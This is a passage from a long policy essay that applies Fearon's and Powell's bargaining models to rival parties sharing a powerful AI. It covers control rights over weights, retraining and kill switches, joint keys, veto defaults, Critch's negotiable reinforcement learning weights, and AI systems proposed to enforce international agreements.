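A rival design would leave China out. In *AGI and World Government*, Forethought argues that the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people) could become a world government in practice. It therefore prefers a coalition of democracies that would operate under temporary rules and give other countries large benefits and credible assurances about their sovereignty. The members would have less to fear from one another than the United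 States and China do, but a country outside the coalition would be in the position of party 2 in Fearon's preventive-war game. It could not make the coalition keep its promises once the coalition had that much power, so the assurances would be credible only if the coalition gave outside countries some leverage before finishing its AI.

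## Control rights that change leverage in one step

Two parties can shift computing hours between them a few at a time, but some kinds of control over an AI can't be divided. For example, party 1 either can train the next model without party 2's agreement or it can't. If such a right also affects who would prevail in a breakdown, handing it over changes leverage in one step, which can end the peaceful path in Fearon's model. Neither Fearon nor Powell wrote about these rights, so the examples below extend their models and use invented odds.

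### What the holder can do the next day

| Right | What its holder can do the next day | What still limits it |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the weights (the stored numbers that make the model run) | Run the model on its own chips and train away any restrictions | It needs chips, and the copy ages |
| Authority to retrain the AI or train its successor | Choose whose aims the next version serves | It needs chips and staff |
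| A casting vote | Settle every question on which the parties are split, perhaps including who gets the other rights | The loser has to obey the vote |
| The power to shut the AI down | Stop the other party's work, or threaten to | A switch that stops everything also stops the holder's own work |
| A majority of the computing power | Run more copies than everyone else together, and perhaps train the successor alone | Chips divide easily, so there may be no jump |

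Going from 49% to 51% of the chips adds only two percentage points of capacity. A majority matters in itself only if votes depend on it or if some task needs more than half of the chips. If training the next model takes 60% of them, leverage jumps at 60%.

How much leverage a right adds also depends on what the party already has. Weights are of little use without chips, so a party with chips gains far more from a copy of the weights than a party without chips. A party's leverage may increase most when it gets the last right it needs to run and improve the AI alone.

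Microsoft and OpenAI have already had to limit a right of this kind. According to TechRadar, their original contract let OpenAI alone declare that it had achieved AGI, after which Microsoft could have lost access to future models. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any such declaration. It also announced that Microsoft's rights would run through 2032 and cover models built after AGI, which reduced how much a declaration would change. A later amendment, which Microsoft published, reduced this further by making OpenAI's payments to Microsoft independent of technological progress. Unlike two rival states, the companies could rely on courts to enforce the new terms.

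Handing over a model can also end the supplier's power to shut it down. According to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic told a US appeals court that it has no kill switch for its models and cannot see how they are used once the Pentagon has deployed them. But the Pentagon could not stop using the models immediately, and Fortune (2026) reported that it allowed six months to phase them out to avoid disrupting critical operations.

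### When a right is too large to yield

Suppose a shared AI runs in two buildings, and party 2 guards both. If party 1 took over both, its chance of winning in a breakdown would rise from 0.4 to 0.8. The parties are very patient, and a breakdown would destroy 20% of the value, so Powell's limit is 25 points.

Party 2 can secure 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 a round by breaking off now. After the handover, party 1 could secure 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so party 2 could count on at most 0.36 and would rather fight than yield both buildings.

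Party 1 has no reason to force the issue unless it gets less than 0.32 of the benefits, which is what a breakdown is worth to it at the old odds. If it already gets 0.35, control of the buildings doesn't change. Even if it gets only 0.30, party 2 can offer it more computing hours for its hospitals and keep the guards in place. The danger arises when party 2 can't give party 1 more of the benefits without also giving up the control right, perhaps because party 1 will not trust work done in a building that party 2 controls.

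The limit of 25 points also assumes that party 2 proposes the terms after the handover. That limit is too high when party 2 hands over the authority to retrain. In the AI version of Fearon's game, the party that deploys the new model makes the offers, so a party that gives up retraining also gives up the right to propose. Even a small jump can then lead a very patient party 2 to fight.

### Splitting a right into steps

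If party 2 hands over one building at a time, the handover has two steps of 20 points, each below the limit. We can check whether this helps by backward induction, solving the last step first and then working back to the start.

Suppose that with one building each, party 1 would get 0.45 of the benefits. Its odds of winning a fight would be 0.6, making a fight worth 0.48 to it, so it would demand the other building. Party 2 would yield, because it could get up to 0.36 by yielding but only 0.32 by fighting. At the start, party 2 can foresee that giving up the first building would leave it with at most 0.36. Fighting now is worth 0.48 to it, so it refuses to give up the first building.

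Smaller steps don't solve the problem. Suppose there were four steps of 10 points and party 1 were dissatisfied after each one. Party 2 would yield the last two steps. But at odds of 0.5, it would fight, because fighting gets it 0.40 and yielding leaves it with 0.36. At the start, it has even more to gain by fighting.

The first step becomes safe if party 1 gets 0.50 of the benefits at the halfway point. Party 1 could expect only 0.48 from a breakdown, so its threat to break off isn't credible. Party 2 also gets 0.50, which is more than it could have secured by fighting at the start. Both parties can therefore accept staying at the halfway point.

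Party 1's share at the halfway point has to be between 0.48 and 0.52. A step of 10 points would widen this range to 0.40–0.52, and a step of 25 points would close it. The distance to the next place where the parties could stop therefore has to stay below 25 points, however many steps they take to get there.

Party 1 must also not be able to take the second building just by announcing that it will. Fearon's unproved conjecture suggests that the halfway division would last if every change needed both parties' consent.

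A long delay before the second handover could replace a resting place. In the unsafe version, party 2 gets 0.55 of the benefits until it hands over the second building. At a discount factor of 0.9, the first step would be worth accepting if party 2 could be sure of keeping that building for ten rounds. At 0.99, it would need a hundred rounds. This would work only if party 1 could not hurry the second handover, which again depends on somebody keeping a promise.

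Some rights can be divided on paper without dividing the leverage they give. For example, party 2 might hold both halves of a key that are needed to unlock the weights. If party 1 receives one half, it can do nothing new. Its leverage increases only when it also receives the second half.

It might be better to divide the authority to retrain by subject. *Owned Edits to a Shared Decision Rule* (O'Hare, 2026) describes a small neural network that several organisations share. Each organisation may change only the decisions about its own subject, such as a part it makes. It submits a short statement of the change, and a neutral body works out the edit to the weights from it. By construction, the edit affects no other subject, and withdrawing it restores the network exactly.

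This is close to what two parties sharing an AI would want, but the network in O'Hare's main synthetic test has 79 parameters and applies a simple accept-or-reject rule. Nobody knows how to confine a change that precisely in a frontier model. Such a model's skills also serve many purposes, so an edit that improves party 1's medical research might also improve its weapons research.

### Joint keys

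The parties could instead hold a right jointly. Shamir's secret sharing, a standard cryptographic method, divides a key into pieces so that a chosen number of them can recover it and any smaller number reveals nothing about it. For two parties, the key can be the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis. Each party gets one other point on the line. Many lines pass through a single point, so neither party can work out the height alone, but they can combine their points to find the line and read off the key.

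The method protects the weights only while they are locked. Once the parties combine their pieces, either could copy the weights unless something else prevents it.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes joint keys for a coalition of nine founding countries led by the United States. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights, and two-thirds of the founders would have to agree to unlock them. Its author calls the note a work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong, but it is one of the few proposals detailed enough to check.

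The United States would have 52% of the votes, so it could settle ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, including whose values the AI follows and when to release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founders. The United States could therefore block any major decision, and so could any four founders.

Under these rules, leverage changes abruptly at several voting thresholds. If the American share of the votes fell from 52% to 49%, the United States would need a partner for every ordinary decision. Its share could also rise. Companies may buy part of the 23% of the equity set aside for later investors, but they get no votes. If they bought all of it and the project counted only voting shares, the United States would hold 52 of the 77 voting shares, or just over two-thirds. Only the rule about founders would then stop it from making major decisions alone.

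The locks on the weights don't quite match the voting rules either. If each founder holds one piece of the weights, any six founders other than the United States could unlock them, although the treaty would give the United States a veto over their release.

Forethought would also give the leaders of every founding country access to kill switches in the data centres, half of which would be in the United States. The switches are meant to stop the United States from seizing the project once it has AGI. *An international project to develop AGI* concedes in a footnote that the United States might not accept this, and suggests that each founder could instead own a fraction of the chips and be able to destroy only those, which would make the right divisible rather than all-or-nothing.

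Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider the opposite rule for shutting down. They study AI chips with a built-in processor that enforces rules signed by several states. The chips could keep working as long as any one of a group of major states signed their licence, so all of those states would have to withhold their signatures to disable anyone's chips. This protects each party from blackmail. Forethought's rule protects better against a seizure and would stop a malfunctioning AI faster.

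A switch that stops everything also changes the jump condition. If the switch raised the share of value destroyed by a breakdown from 20% to 40%, very patient parties could avoid a breakdown despite a jump of up to 67 points under Powell's condition. But an accident or a bluff would then do them more harm.

### What happens when the parties do not agree

With a veto, much depends on what happens while the parties disagree. Recent proposals for international AI bodies have different answers.

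*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the most direct example of a body run by the United States and China. The draft agreement would halt the development of more capable general AI rather than share an AI between the two countries, but a body that did share one could use the same decision rules. An Executive Council, at first made up of the United States and China, would act only by consensus. Each member could also veto the decisions of a technical body.

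The draft also gives both countries a say over individual training runs. It would ban runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector at the site, and either could refuse. A similar rule for a shared AI would require both parties' consent to retrain it.

Aarne and Petrie's basic plan also requires every approving state to sign a new set of rules, but the old rules expire after a fixed period, such as three months. If the states have not agreed on new rules by then, the chips lock. Any approving state can therefore shut down all the chips by refusing to sign, whereas without an expiry date it could only block changes to the rules. Aarne and Petrie worry most about a state that secretly frees its own chips and then refuses to sign, so that only the other states' chips lock.

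Their remedy is to let a majority of the approving states extend the old rules. But with only two parties, a majority means both, so either could still refuse in order to force concessions from the other. If one signature were enough, a party could agree to stricter rules and secretly extend the old ones for some of its own chips. Expired chips could instead fall back on a basic set of permitted uses, but Aarne and Petrie think this would be very hard to build into early versions.

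| Proposal | Who must agree to a change | What happens if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | The United States and China | The old rules continue |
| Aarne and Petrie | Every approving state | The old rules expire unless a majority extends them |
| Forethought, major decisions | Two-thirds of votes and of founders | The project does not act |
| Forethought, other decisions | A majority of votes | The United States can decide alone |

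Keeping the old rules when the parties disagree is the safest default for leverage, because nobody gains a new power by refusing to agree. But it can lock in an outdated division. Suppose the parties split the benefits equally and a breakdown would destroy 20% of the value. Party 1 can credibly threaten to break off, and so overcome party 2's veto, only once its chance of prevailing after a breakdown exceeds 0.625. Until then, party 2 can block any change, even if party 1 now supplies most of the chips.

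A veto can also block an urgent correction. With three or more parties, majority voting would stop any one party from blocking a correction, but Aarne and Petrie warn that the others could then collude against that party, for example by slowing a type of chip that few of them use. They add that when every state must agree to a new safety rule, the state most willing to take risks sets the level of safety for all.

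Scher and colleagues would let the head of the technical body tighten certain limits immediately in an emergency. The change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. This is a sensible compromise, but the draft also lets each member veto the technical body's decisions, and a member could read that as permission to end an urgent change sooner. If a shared AI used the same rule, the parties could restore their old weights after thirty days, but they could not undo what either had learned or built in the meantime. An emergency power would be safest if it could only pause the AI or restore an earlier version, and never give one party more weight.

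### Giving both parties a copy

Copying the weights removes the jump in leverage that occurs when only one party has them. Party 2 can give party 1 a copy and keep its own, so it loses less leverage than it would by handing over a building. This is part of the appeal of Goldstein and Salib's joint laboratory. The parties would have to repeat the exchange with every new model.

But giving each party a copy also makes it easier to leave. Suppose a breakdown would then destroy only 5% of the value instead of 20%. Powell's limit would fall from 25 points to about 5. A 10-point shift in control of the chips, which the parties could have handled without fighting before, might now make them fight. Copies are therefore safer if the parties have already settled who controls the computing power.

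Easier exit doesn't always make exit more attractive, though. In Aarne and Petrie's simple model of an agreement between two powers, neither wants to defect as long as

W(1 − r)q < 1

Here W is the value of winning an AI race compared with keeping the agreement, r is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and q is the first defector's chance of winning. If W is 1.5 and r is 0.1, the agreement holds while q is below 0.74. If W is 2 and r is still 0.1, q has to be below about 0.56. When both parties have the shared AI and enough chips to respond quickly, q should stay close to a half. As Aarne and Petrie acknowledge, this calculation probably understates how tempting defection is, because it treats losing to a rival as no better than a catastrophe.

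Each copy of the AI also adds to the risk of theft. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) warns that private companies may be unable to secure very powerful AIs. A theft could shift leverage even if neither party has conceded anything.

### Pairing one transfer with another

The last remedy is a swap. Suppose each party's odds are 0.5, and party 2 gives party 1 a right that raises party 1's odds by 0.3. In return, party 1 gives up chips, which lowers its odds by 0.2. Party 1's odds then rise only to 0.6, which is well within the limit if a breakdown would destroy 20% of the value and party 2 keeps the right to propose terms.

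The swap fails if either party has to go first. If party 2 goes first, party 1's odds rise to 0.8 and party 2 can be sure of at most 0.36, less than the 0.40 it would get by fighting at the start. If party 1 goes first, its odds fall to 0.3. Party 2 could then secure 0.56 by breaking off but at most 0.52 by completing the swap, so it would keep the chips and refuse to hand over the right.

Both transfers therefore have to happen together. With chips like those Aarne and Petrie describe, one update signed by both parties might simultaneously change who can approve retraining and who can use which chips. Moving the chips themselves takes longer, and a party that still has them in its building could try to break the lock.

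The parties would also have to agree on what each right is worth, and nobody has measured how far any of these rights would shift the odds. If the real figures were 35 and 5 points instead of 30 and 20, a swap that seemed to shift the odds by 10 points would shift them by 30.

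## An agreed policy that moves priority between the parties

In the bargaining models, a party's share of the AI grows because the party has leverage or makes the offers. A share can also change because both parties planned it. If they disagree about what will happen, then under the agreement that suits them both best, the AI gives more weight over time to the aims of whichever party predicted events better. Andrew Critch proved this in 2017 in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, and he and Stuart Russell gave another version of the result in *Servant of Many Masters*.

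In both papers, a policy is a plan for what the AI will do after anything it might observe. It is Pareto optimal if no other policy is better for one party without being worse for the other, with each party judging by its own beliefs. The parties choose the policy before the AI starts work. Each knows what the other believes, and they still disagree.

### A bet that both parties expect to win

Critch and Russell give the example of a robot that divides a cake between its two owners. Each owner values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Party 1 is 90% sure the cake will be red, and party 2 is 90% sure it will be green. Neither cares about the colour.

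If the robot always splits the cake, each party gets 20. If it gives all of a red cake to party 1 and all of a green cake to party 2, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this policy.

A robot that maximised a fixed weighted sum of the parties' benefits could not follow the agreed policy. If party 1's weight were between one third and two thirds, the robot would split every cake. Outside that range, it would give the whole cake to the same party whatever the colour. Any fixed weights therefore leave at least one party worse off, by its own estimate, than under the agreed policy, and roughly equal weights leave both worse off.

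The economist John Harsanyi showed that fixed weights are enough when the parties have the same beliefs. Critch's rule is consistent with this, because its weights change only when the parties' predictions differ.

### How the weights change

The AI starts with weights w₁ and w₂, and at each step chooses the action that maximises

w₁ × P₁ × E₁ + w₂ × P₂ × E₂

P₁ is the probability party 1 assigned in advance to everything the AI has since observed, taking the AI's actions as given. E₁ is the benefit party 1 would now expect from the action, given its own beliefs. P₂ and E₂ are the same for party 2.

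Only the ratio of the weights matters, so we can rescale them after each observation to add up to 1:

new w₁ = w₁p₁ / (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the parties gave to the latest observation. The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule for revising the probabilities of two hypotheses after new evidence.

The proof explains the resemblance. Because the AI can choose at random between policies, the pairs of benefits that the parties can expect form a convex region. Every Pareto-optimal policy therefore maximises some fixed weighted sum of the benefits the parties expect at the start, with weights w₁ and w₂. An AI would expect the same sum if a coin, weighted w₁ to w₂, had chosen between two worlds and the AI did not know the result. In one world, party 1 is right about the facts and only its aims count, and in the other the same is true of party 2. The AI would use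 each observation to work out which world it was in.

The coin exists only in the proof, and the AI learns nothing about whose aims are better. In practice, changing the weights settles a bet between the parties. Critch and Russell compare this to two people betting $100 on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959. The birth year affects nothing else they do, but because of the bet it determines who gets the money.

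### Three signals in a row

Suppose a shared AI tests a new research method every quarter. Party 1 thinks the method has a 0.9 probability of working each time, and party 2 thinks the probability is 0.5. They start with equal weights. If the method works in the first quarter, party 1's weight becomes 0.45/(0.45 + 0.25), or about 0.64.

| Results so far | Party 1's weight | Party 2's weight |
|---|---|---|
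| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One success | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| Two successes | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| Three successes | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| Three successes, then a failure | 0.54 | 0.46 |

One failure nearly cancels three successes because party 1 thought failure was very unlikely. If the first result were a failure, party 2's weight would jump to 0.83.

Before the first test, party 1 expects its weight afterwards to average 0.9 × 0.64 + 0.1 × 0.17, or about 0.6. Party 2 expects the same for itself. These expectations can't both be right, since the weights add up to 1, but they are why both parties prefer the bet to fixed equal weights.

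Over many quarters, nearly all the weight goes to the party whose forecast is closer to the truth, even if neither is exactly right. With these forecasts, that is party 1 if the method works more than about 73% of the time, and party 2 if it works less often.

Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, tested the rule with an AI moving across a small grid. The two parties wanted it to reach different squares. Party 1 believed every move would succeed, while party 2 believed a fifth of moves would go astray. In a world where every move succeeded, the AI first headed for party 2's square, then turned towards party 1's after eight successful moves. Under the rule, eight successes multiply the ratio of party 1's weight to party 2's by about six. In a world where moves could go astray, the first move went astray, which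 party 1 had considered impossible, so its weight fell to zero permanently.

### Should the parties want this policy?

One objection is that reasonable parties might stop disagreeing once they talk. Robert Aumann proved that two people who start from the same beliefs, and who have common knowledge of each other's current opinions, must agree. Critch told Filan (2020) that these conditions are far from realistic. People from different cultures start from different beliefs, and two people arguing about whether an AI will cause "distress" may not mean the same thing by the word. But this reply weakens Critch's theorem, which assumes that each party knows exactly what the other believes.

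Getting the parties to state their beliefs is a further problem. In NeurIPS's published reviews of *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which reported the grid experiment, one referee doubted that people could or would describe their beliefs precisely enough. Another thought the rule would discourage lying, because a party gains by supplying a model that predicts well. This is only partly true. In the example, party 1 could raise its average weight after one test from 0.595 to 0.600 by claiming to be certain of success, so it would gain slightly from lying if it cared only about that average.

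The referee who worried about stating beliefs also thought that people often prefer a fair deal to a Pareto-optimal one that favours the other side. The cake example gives some support to this. The parties agree to the bet only because at least one of them is badly wrong, and the bet produces a total benefit of 30 whatever the colour turns out to be, while splitting the cake produces 40.

Economists call this "spurious unanimity". *A Case for Incomplete Markets* (Blume, Cogley and colleagues, 2015) illustrates it with a town that votes unanimously to renovate its pedestrian mall. Half the residents expect crowds of tourists to bring in business, and the other half expect a pleasant street without crowds. Everyone knows that half the town will be disappointed, so the unanimous vote is a poor argument for the renovation. In a similar example from *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective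 Decisions* (2025), two politicians with opposite beliefs reach the same verdict on a reform, and following that verdict leads to the wrong choice.

Critch does not recommend the policy either. He told Filan that the theorem describes what Pareto-optimal agreements look like, and that many bad outcomes can follow from them. He values Pareto optimality because a deal that wastes no possible gain is more likely to be better for each party than not cooperating, which makes the parties more likely to cooperate.

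### When the losing party can leave

Critch and Russell note that settling bets in this way could make negotiations more successful only if the parties still uphold the contract after the bets are settled. Later work on risk sharing often assumes this too. In *Full Subgame-Perfect Implementation of Optimal Risk Sharing on an Infinite Menu*, Ogaku (2025) designs a procedure that leads participants to an efficient division of risk even if they disagree about the probabilities, but they must commit to the procedure beforehand.

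No published work seems to combine Critch's result with the bargaining models' idea of a dissatisfied party, so the calculations here extend both. For simplicity, they use a party's weight as the fraction of the benefits it receives.

Suppose the method has worked three times and the tests then end, so that party 2 keeps a weight of about 0.15. If it would still prevail in a breakdown half the time, and a breakdown would destroy 20% of the value, it expects 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 from breaking off. Party 2 would therefore rather break off. It would already prefer to do so after one success, with a weight of 0.36.

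If more tests are coming, party 2 may stay. As long as it still gives each success a probability of 0.5, it sees the three successes as bad luck and expects its weight to recover, to an average of 0.27 after one more test, 0.38 after two and 0.47 after three. Desai and colleagues found something similar when they estimated the losing party's expectations at each point on the grid. Party 2 thought the AI would probably reach party 2's square, and its expectations fell sharply only when the AI turned away. A party that learns from its mistakes may therefore be more likely to leave, because it stops expecting to win its weight back.

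These figures assume that the odds in a breakdown stay even. If the odds depend on the weights, the result depends on how sensitive they are to them. After three successes, with b = 0.5, party 2 could still get about 0.26 from a breakdown, so it would be dissatisfied with 0.15. With b = 1, it could get only 0.12 and would stay, because it has lost leverage along with weight.

When sensitivity is high, the winning party may be the one to break the agreement. With b = 2, three successes would make party 1 certain to prevail. If the next test failed, the policy would cut party 1's weight from 0.85 to 0.54, but party 1 could get 0.8 by breaking off. After gaining weight from its earlier successes, it would therefore leave rather than accept the reduction for a failure.

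### Capping the weights

The parties could agree that neither weight may fall below a certain level. *Short-Term Momentum and Long-Term Reversal of Returns* (Beker and Espino, 2015) studies an economy in which people with different beliefs share risk, but anyone can withdraw and live on their own income. In the best arrangement that nobody would abandon, two people's weights follow Critch's formula until one person's weight reaches the lowest level at which they would stay, when it stops falling. Both people keep a positive share forever, even if one is always wrong. Without this floor, the person with less accurate beliefs would eventually lose almost everything.

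In the example with even odds, a floor of 0.4 would keep both parties from becoming dissatisfied. (Beker and Espino's floor could be lower, because it takes account of a party's hopes of recovering.) Party 1's weight would stay between 0.4 and 0.6. Before the first test, party 1 would expect an average weight of 0.58, almost as much as without the cap. Party 2 would expect exactly 0.5, the same as with fixed weights. The cap removes all of party 2's expected gain because party 2 was betting on a failure that would have raised its weight to 0.83. Party 2 would probably want something in return, such as a higher starting weight.

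A cap has to be tighter when leverage depends on the weights. With b = 2, a weight of 0.6 would let party 1 get 0.56 from a breakdown, so it would not accept a fall to 0.4 after a failure. The parties would have to keep the weights between about 0.46 and 0.54, which leaves them little weight to bet.

Blume and colleagues studied the effect of caps by simulating financial markets. They compared markets where two groups of traders could bet freely on their different beliefs with markets that restricted this betting. The traders' estimates of an event's probability ranged from 0.45 to 0.55, and the true probability was 0.5. In the worst case for the worse-off group, limiting debts to two years' average income was worth as much as a permanent 2.7% rise in that group's consumption. When the true probability could also be anywhere in that range, the gain rose to 20%.

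A tax on trades did almost as well as the debt limit when the true probability was 0.5, but did worse when the probability could differ from 0.5, partly because the tax also discouraged useful insurance. The tax slows losses but doesn't limit how large they can become. The parties to a shared AI could similarly slow the movement of the weights by counting each result half as much. Three successes would then raise party 1's weight to 0.71 instead of 0.85, but a long enough run of successes would still leave party 2 with almost no weight.

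Debt limits can also interfere with insurance. Blume and colleagues found that the best limit was 36% of a year's income, just above the 33% that traders with the same beliefs would borrow to even out their incomes. Capping an AI's weights should do less harm, because even with fixed weights the AI can send more help to a party that has suffered an earthquake. A cap on computing hours would be easier to check, but it could block that help.

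### Resetting the weights

The parties could instead agree to return to equal weights on a fixed schedule. Suppose three successes have left party 2 with a weight of 0.15, the odds in a breakdown are still even, and party 2 has a discount factor of 0.9. It would stay only if the reset were at most three rounds away, because the later rounds at 0.5 would then make up for the rounds before the reset. With a discount factor of 0.99, it would wait up to 33 rounds.

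Resetting the weights makes the bets less valuable. At a discount factor of 0.9, a higher weight that lasts only three rounds is worth 27% as much as one that lasts forever. Frequent resets therefore bring the policy close to fixed weights, and the parties lose most of what they hoped to gain by betting.

The parties would need to set the schedule at the start. After three successes, returning to equal weights would hurt party 1, so it would have no reason to agree to an unplanned reset unless party 2 could credibly threaten to leave. Even changes that would help both sides may be hard to find later. In *Individual and Collective Welfare in Risk Sharing with Many States*, Echenique and Pourbabaee (2024) studied people who dislike risk and may renegotiate after a random shock to their agreement. If each person insists on at least a small improvement, the chance that any new deal satisfies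 everyone shrinks exponentially as the number of possible future states grows.

A scheduled reset also requires the winner to accept it. With even odds, party 1 would accept, since equal weights are worth 0.5 to it and a breakdown only 0.4. With b = 2, a single success would raise what party 1 could get from a breakdown to 0.63. It would then refuse to return to equal weights unless something, perhaps the AI itself, could hold it to the policy.

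## Whether the AI can enforce the bargain over itself

In Powell's model, party 2 breaks off because party 1 is about to grow stronger and cannot commit to keeping the agreement afterward. A shared AI might enforce that commitment. The parties could build the agreed division into the system, which would keep dividing its service the same way after one of them had grown stronger. The system could also hold a winning party to a scheduled reset of the weights.

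The LessWrong forum post *freeing thucydides* (2026) makes this argument for rival states in general and credits the idea to Buck Shlegeris. People within a state can rely on contracts because the state punishes whoever breaks them. The American states created such an enforcer over themselves when they gave a federal government control of their armed forces. But rival powers have never trusted a global institution with enough force to bind them. The post argues that an AI in control of weapons could come with strong guarantees that it would follow fixed rules indefinitely, which no human institution can offer.

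*Treaty-Following AI* proposes a milder version without weapons, in which AI agents follow a state's instructions unless doing so would break a designated treaty. A shared AI of this kind would refuse to help party 1 seize the data centre and would keep giving party 2 its agreed computing hours.

### What an enforcer does to Powell's condition

In the earlier example, the benefits are worth 100 in total and party 1's odds are about to rise from 0.3 to 0.7. Party 2 can lock in 56 by breaking off now. Party 1 can lock in 24 now but 56 from the next round on, so it can credibly offer party 2 only 44.6.

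If the AI could bind party 1 completely, party 1 could promise any later division. It would accept anything above 24 overall, which leaves up to 76 for party 2. Both parties would prefer any permanent share for party 1 between 0.24 and 0.44 to a breakdown. In general, bargaining would fail only if M₁ + M₂ were more than B, which never happens because a breakdown is wasteful. Party 1's future leverage, M₁′, does not appear in this condition, so no shift in bargaining power would be large enough to make bargaining fail.

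Much weaker enforcement may be enough. Suppose the AI reduces what party 1 could secure by breaking the agreement by a fraction f. Bargaining then fails only if

M₂ > 1 + δ[B − (1 − f)M₁′]

With these numbers, a deal becomes possible once f reaches about 0.21. That deal gives party 2 everything in the first round and most of the surplus afterwards. A steady share of 0.34 for party 1, in the middle of the range, requires an f of about 0.39. An AI that left party 1 with nothing in two out of five attempts to break the agreement would therefore be reliable enough. But a failed attempt must leave party 1 worse off, because if the AI only restored the old division, party 1 would have nothing to lose by trying.

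On Fearon's peaceful path, an enforcer can leave both parties' total payoffs unchanged. With p(x) = x, δ = 0.9 and a breakdown cost of 0.5, party 1 could take a share of 0.55 at once and bind itself never to ask for more. Party 1 would then get 5.5 and party 2 would get 4.5, the same as when party 1 gradually takes everything. Parties that don't mind risk would therefore have no reason to give up anything for an enforcer, although it would make a great difference to the people who live with the AI in later rounds.

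### Agreeing before anyone knows who will be ahead

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that the United States and China might gain most by agreeing to share future resources before either knows which of them would otherwise win a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to take nearly everything. In its example, the winner of a race would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Each government values every tenfold increase in resources equally, so racing at even odds is worth no more to it than a guaranteed 100 units. An equal split would give each of them 5,000.

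The surplus is what remains after each side has received just enough to prefer a deal to the race.

| Chance that the United States would win | Surplus, as a share of all resources |
|---|---|
| 50% | 98% |
| 90% | 60% |
| 95% | 37% |
| 99% | 9% |

Both governments would accept an equal split as long as this chance was between about 8% and 92%. The surplus also shrinks on average as they wait, because a move away from even odds reduces it by more than an equal move towards them increases it. If the government that is ahead wants to hold out for better terms, the other can offer it a larger share now, taken from the surplus that waiting would destroy.

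These figures depend heavily on how much the governments dislike risk. In Powell's model, the surplus is what a breakdown would destroy. Forethought's race destroys nothing, so the surplus exists only because the governments prefer a safe share to a gamble. If each government valued 10,000 units twice as much as 5,000, there would be no surplus, whatever the odds.

Forethought considers four ways to enforce such an agreement.

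| Mechanism | How it would work | What could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced growth | Both sides grow in step and retaliate against small breaches | One side secretly builds something decisive |
| Staged renegotiation | The agreement covers a limited period, such as 20 years | Both sides race for the stronger position before it ends |
| Self-commitment | Each side gives its own AI the power to retaliate, or to penalise its own breaches | The other side can't confirm what that AI will do |
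| Joint enforcer | Both sides build an impartial military under AI control | One side captures or influences it |

Balanced growth has precedents in arms control. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences against nuclear weapons so that each side remained vulnerable to the other and had less reason to defect. Forethought suggests that two AI powers might likewise agree to preserve some way to disable each other's systems.

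The joint enforcer most closely resembles a shared AI that enforces its own division. Nobody has built a force strong enough to police the great powers, partly because it would always have been the most valuable thing to capture. Forethought answers that the two sides would design the controlling AI together, so in principle they could make it tamper-proof and easy to verify. Its author is "fairly unsure" whether any of these mechanisms would make such a deal possible, but "more hopeful than not". Leaders might find even mechanisms that would work too strange and untested to rely on.

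Staged agreements can fail for the reason Powell gives. Suppose the AI enforces a division for a fixed number of rounds, and party 1's odds rise from 0.3 to 0.7 by the time enforcement ends. Even if party 2 received everything until then and proposed the terms afterwards, it would accept only an agreement that lasted at least 24 rounds. If party 1 proposed the terms afterwards instead, the agreement would have to last at least 55 rounds. With one round a year, a 20-year agreement would be too short in either case.

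### Making a promise expensive to break

*Demonstrating Restraint* examines what the United States could do on its own to convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. In its formal model, adapted from Fearon and Powell, a state may be restrained or aggressive. The state sends a signal, and its rival decides whether to attack. If the rival does not attack, the state gains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to exploit it.

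In this model, spending money in advance does not prove that a state is restrained. An aggressive state would spend it too, since it gains even more than a restrained one if its rival holds back. A penalty for breaking the promise can work only if it is at least as large as the gain from exploiting the advantage. Damage to a state's reputation is unlikely to be that large, since a state with overwhelming power would depend much less on what others thought of it. The people in charge may also change, or change their minds, once domination becomes possible.

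The paper therefore looks for material penalties. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy them. In the numerical example, no deal is possible unless party 1 risks losing something worth about 12 rounds of the shared AI's entire benefits. *Demonstrating Restraint* warns that a loss that seems enormous today might be trivial to a country with powerful AI, which might also take the chips back by force. The host could destroy them at the first sign of an attack, so an aggressor would have to strike the host and its own rival at the same time.

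Two further ideas would build the limits into machines. "Active shields" are weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. "Automatic degradation" would lock or destroy a side's important assets, for example by cutting power to its military data centres, if that side struck first. Similarly, under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, United Nations sanctions would return automatically after a complaint unless the Security Council voted otherwise. Active shields and automatic degradation both need sensors that neither side can fool, and it is easier for sensors to detect that a weapon has crossed a border than to establish who started a war.

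In the hardest case, rivals are confident that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and will want to use it against them. *Demonstrating Restraint* concludes that a credible promise of restraint would be difficult in this case, though perhaps feasible with great policy effort and technical breakthroughs. It finds better prospects where rivals doubt that such an advantage is possible, or that the United States would abuse it. The promise would then only have to reduce their fear enough to keep them from attacking, and perhaps only until they caught up.

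### When both sides can bind themselves

The ability to make binding commitments can also cause bargaining to break down. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes two AI agents that each choose a program to bargain for them. Each program sets a demand and a fallback plan in case the talks fail, and it can take the other agent's program into account. For example, it might demand everything if it can prove that the other program would give in, and otherwise insist on at least half. If one agent locks in a demand for 50% and the other for 70%, each carries out its fallback plan, which may be to fight.

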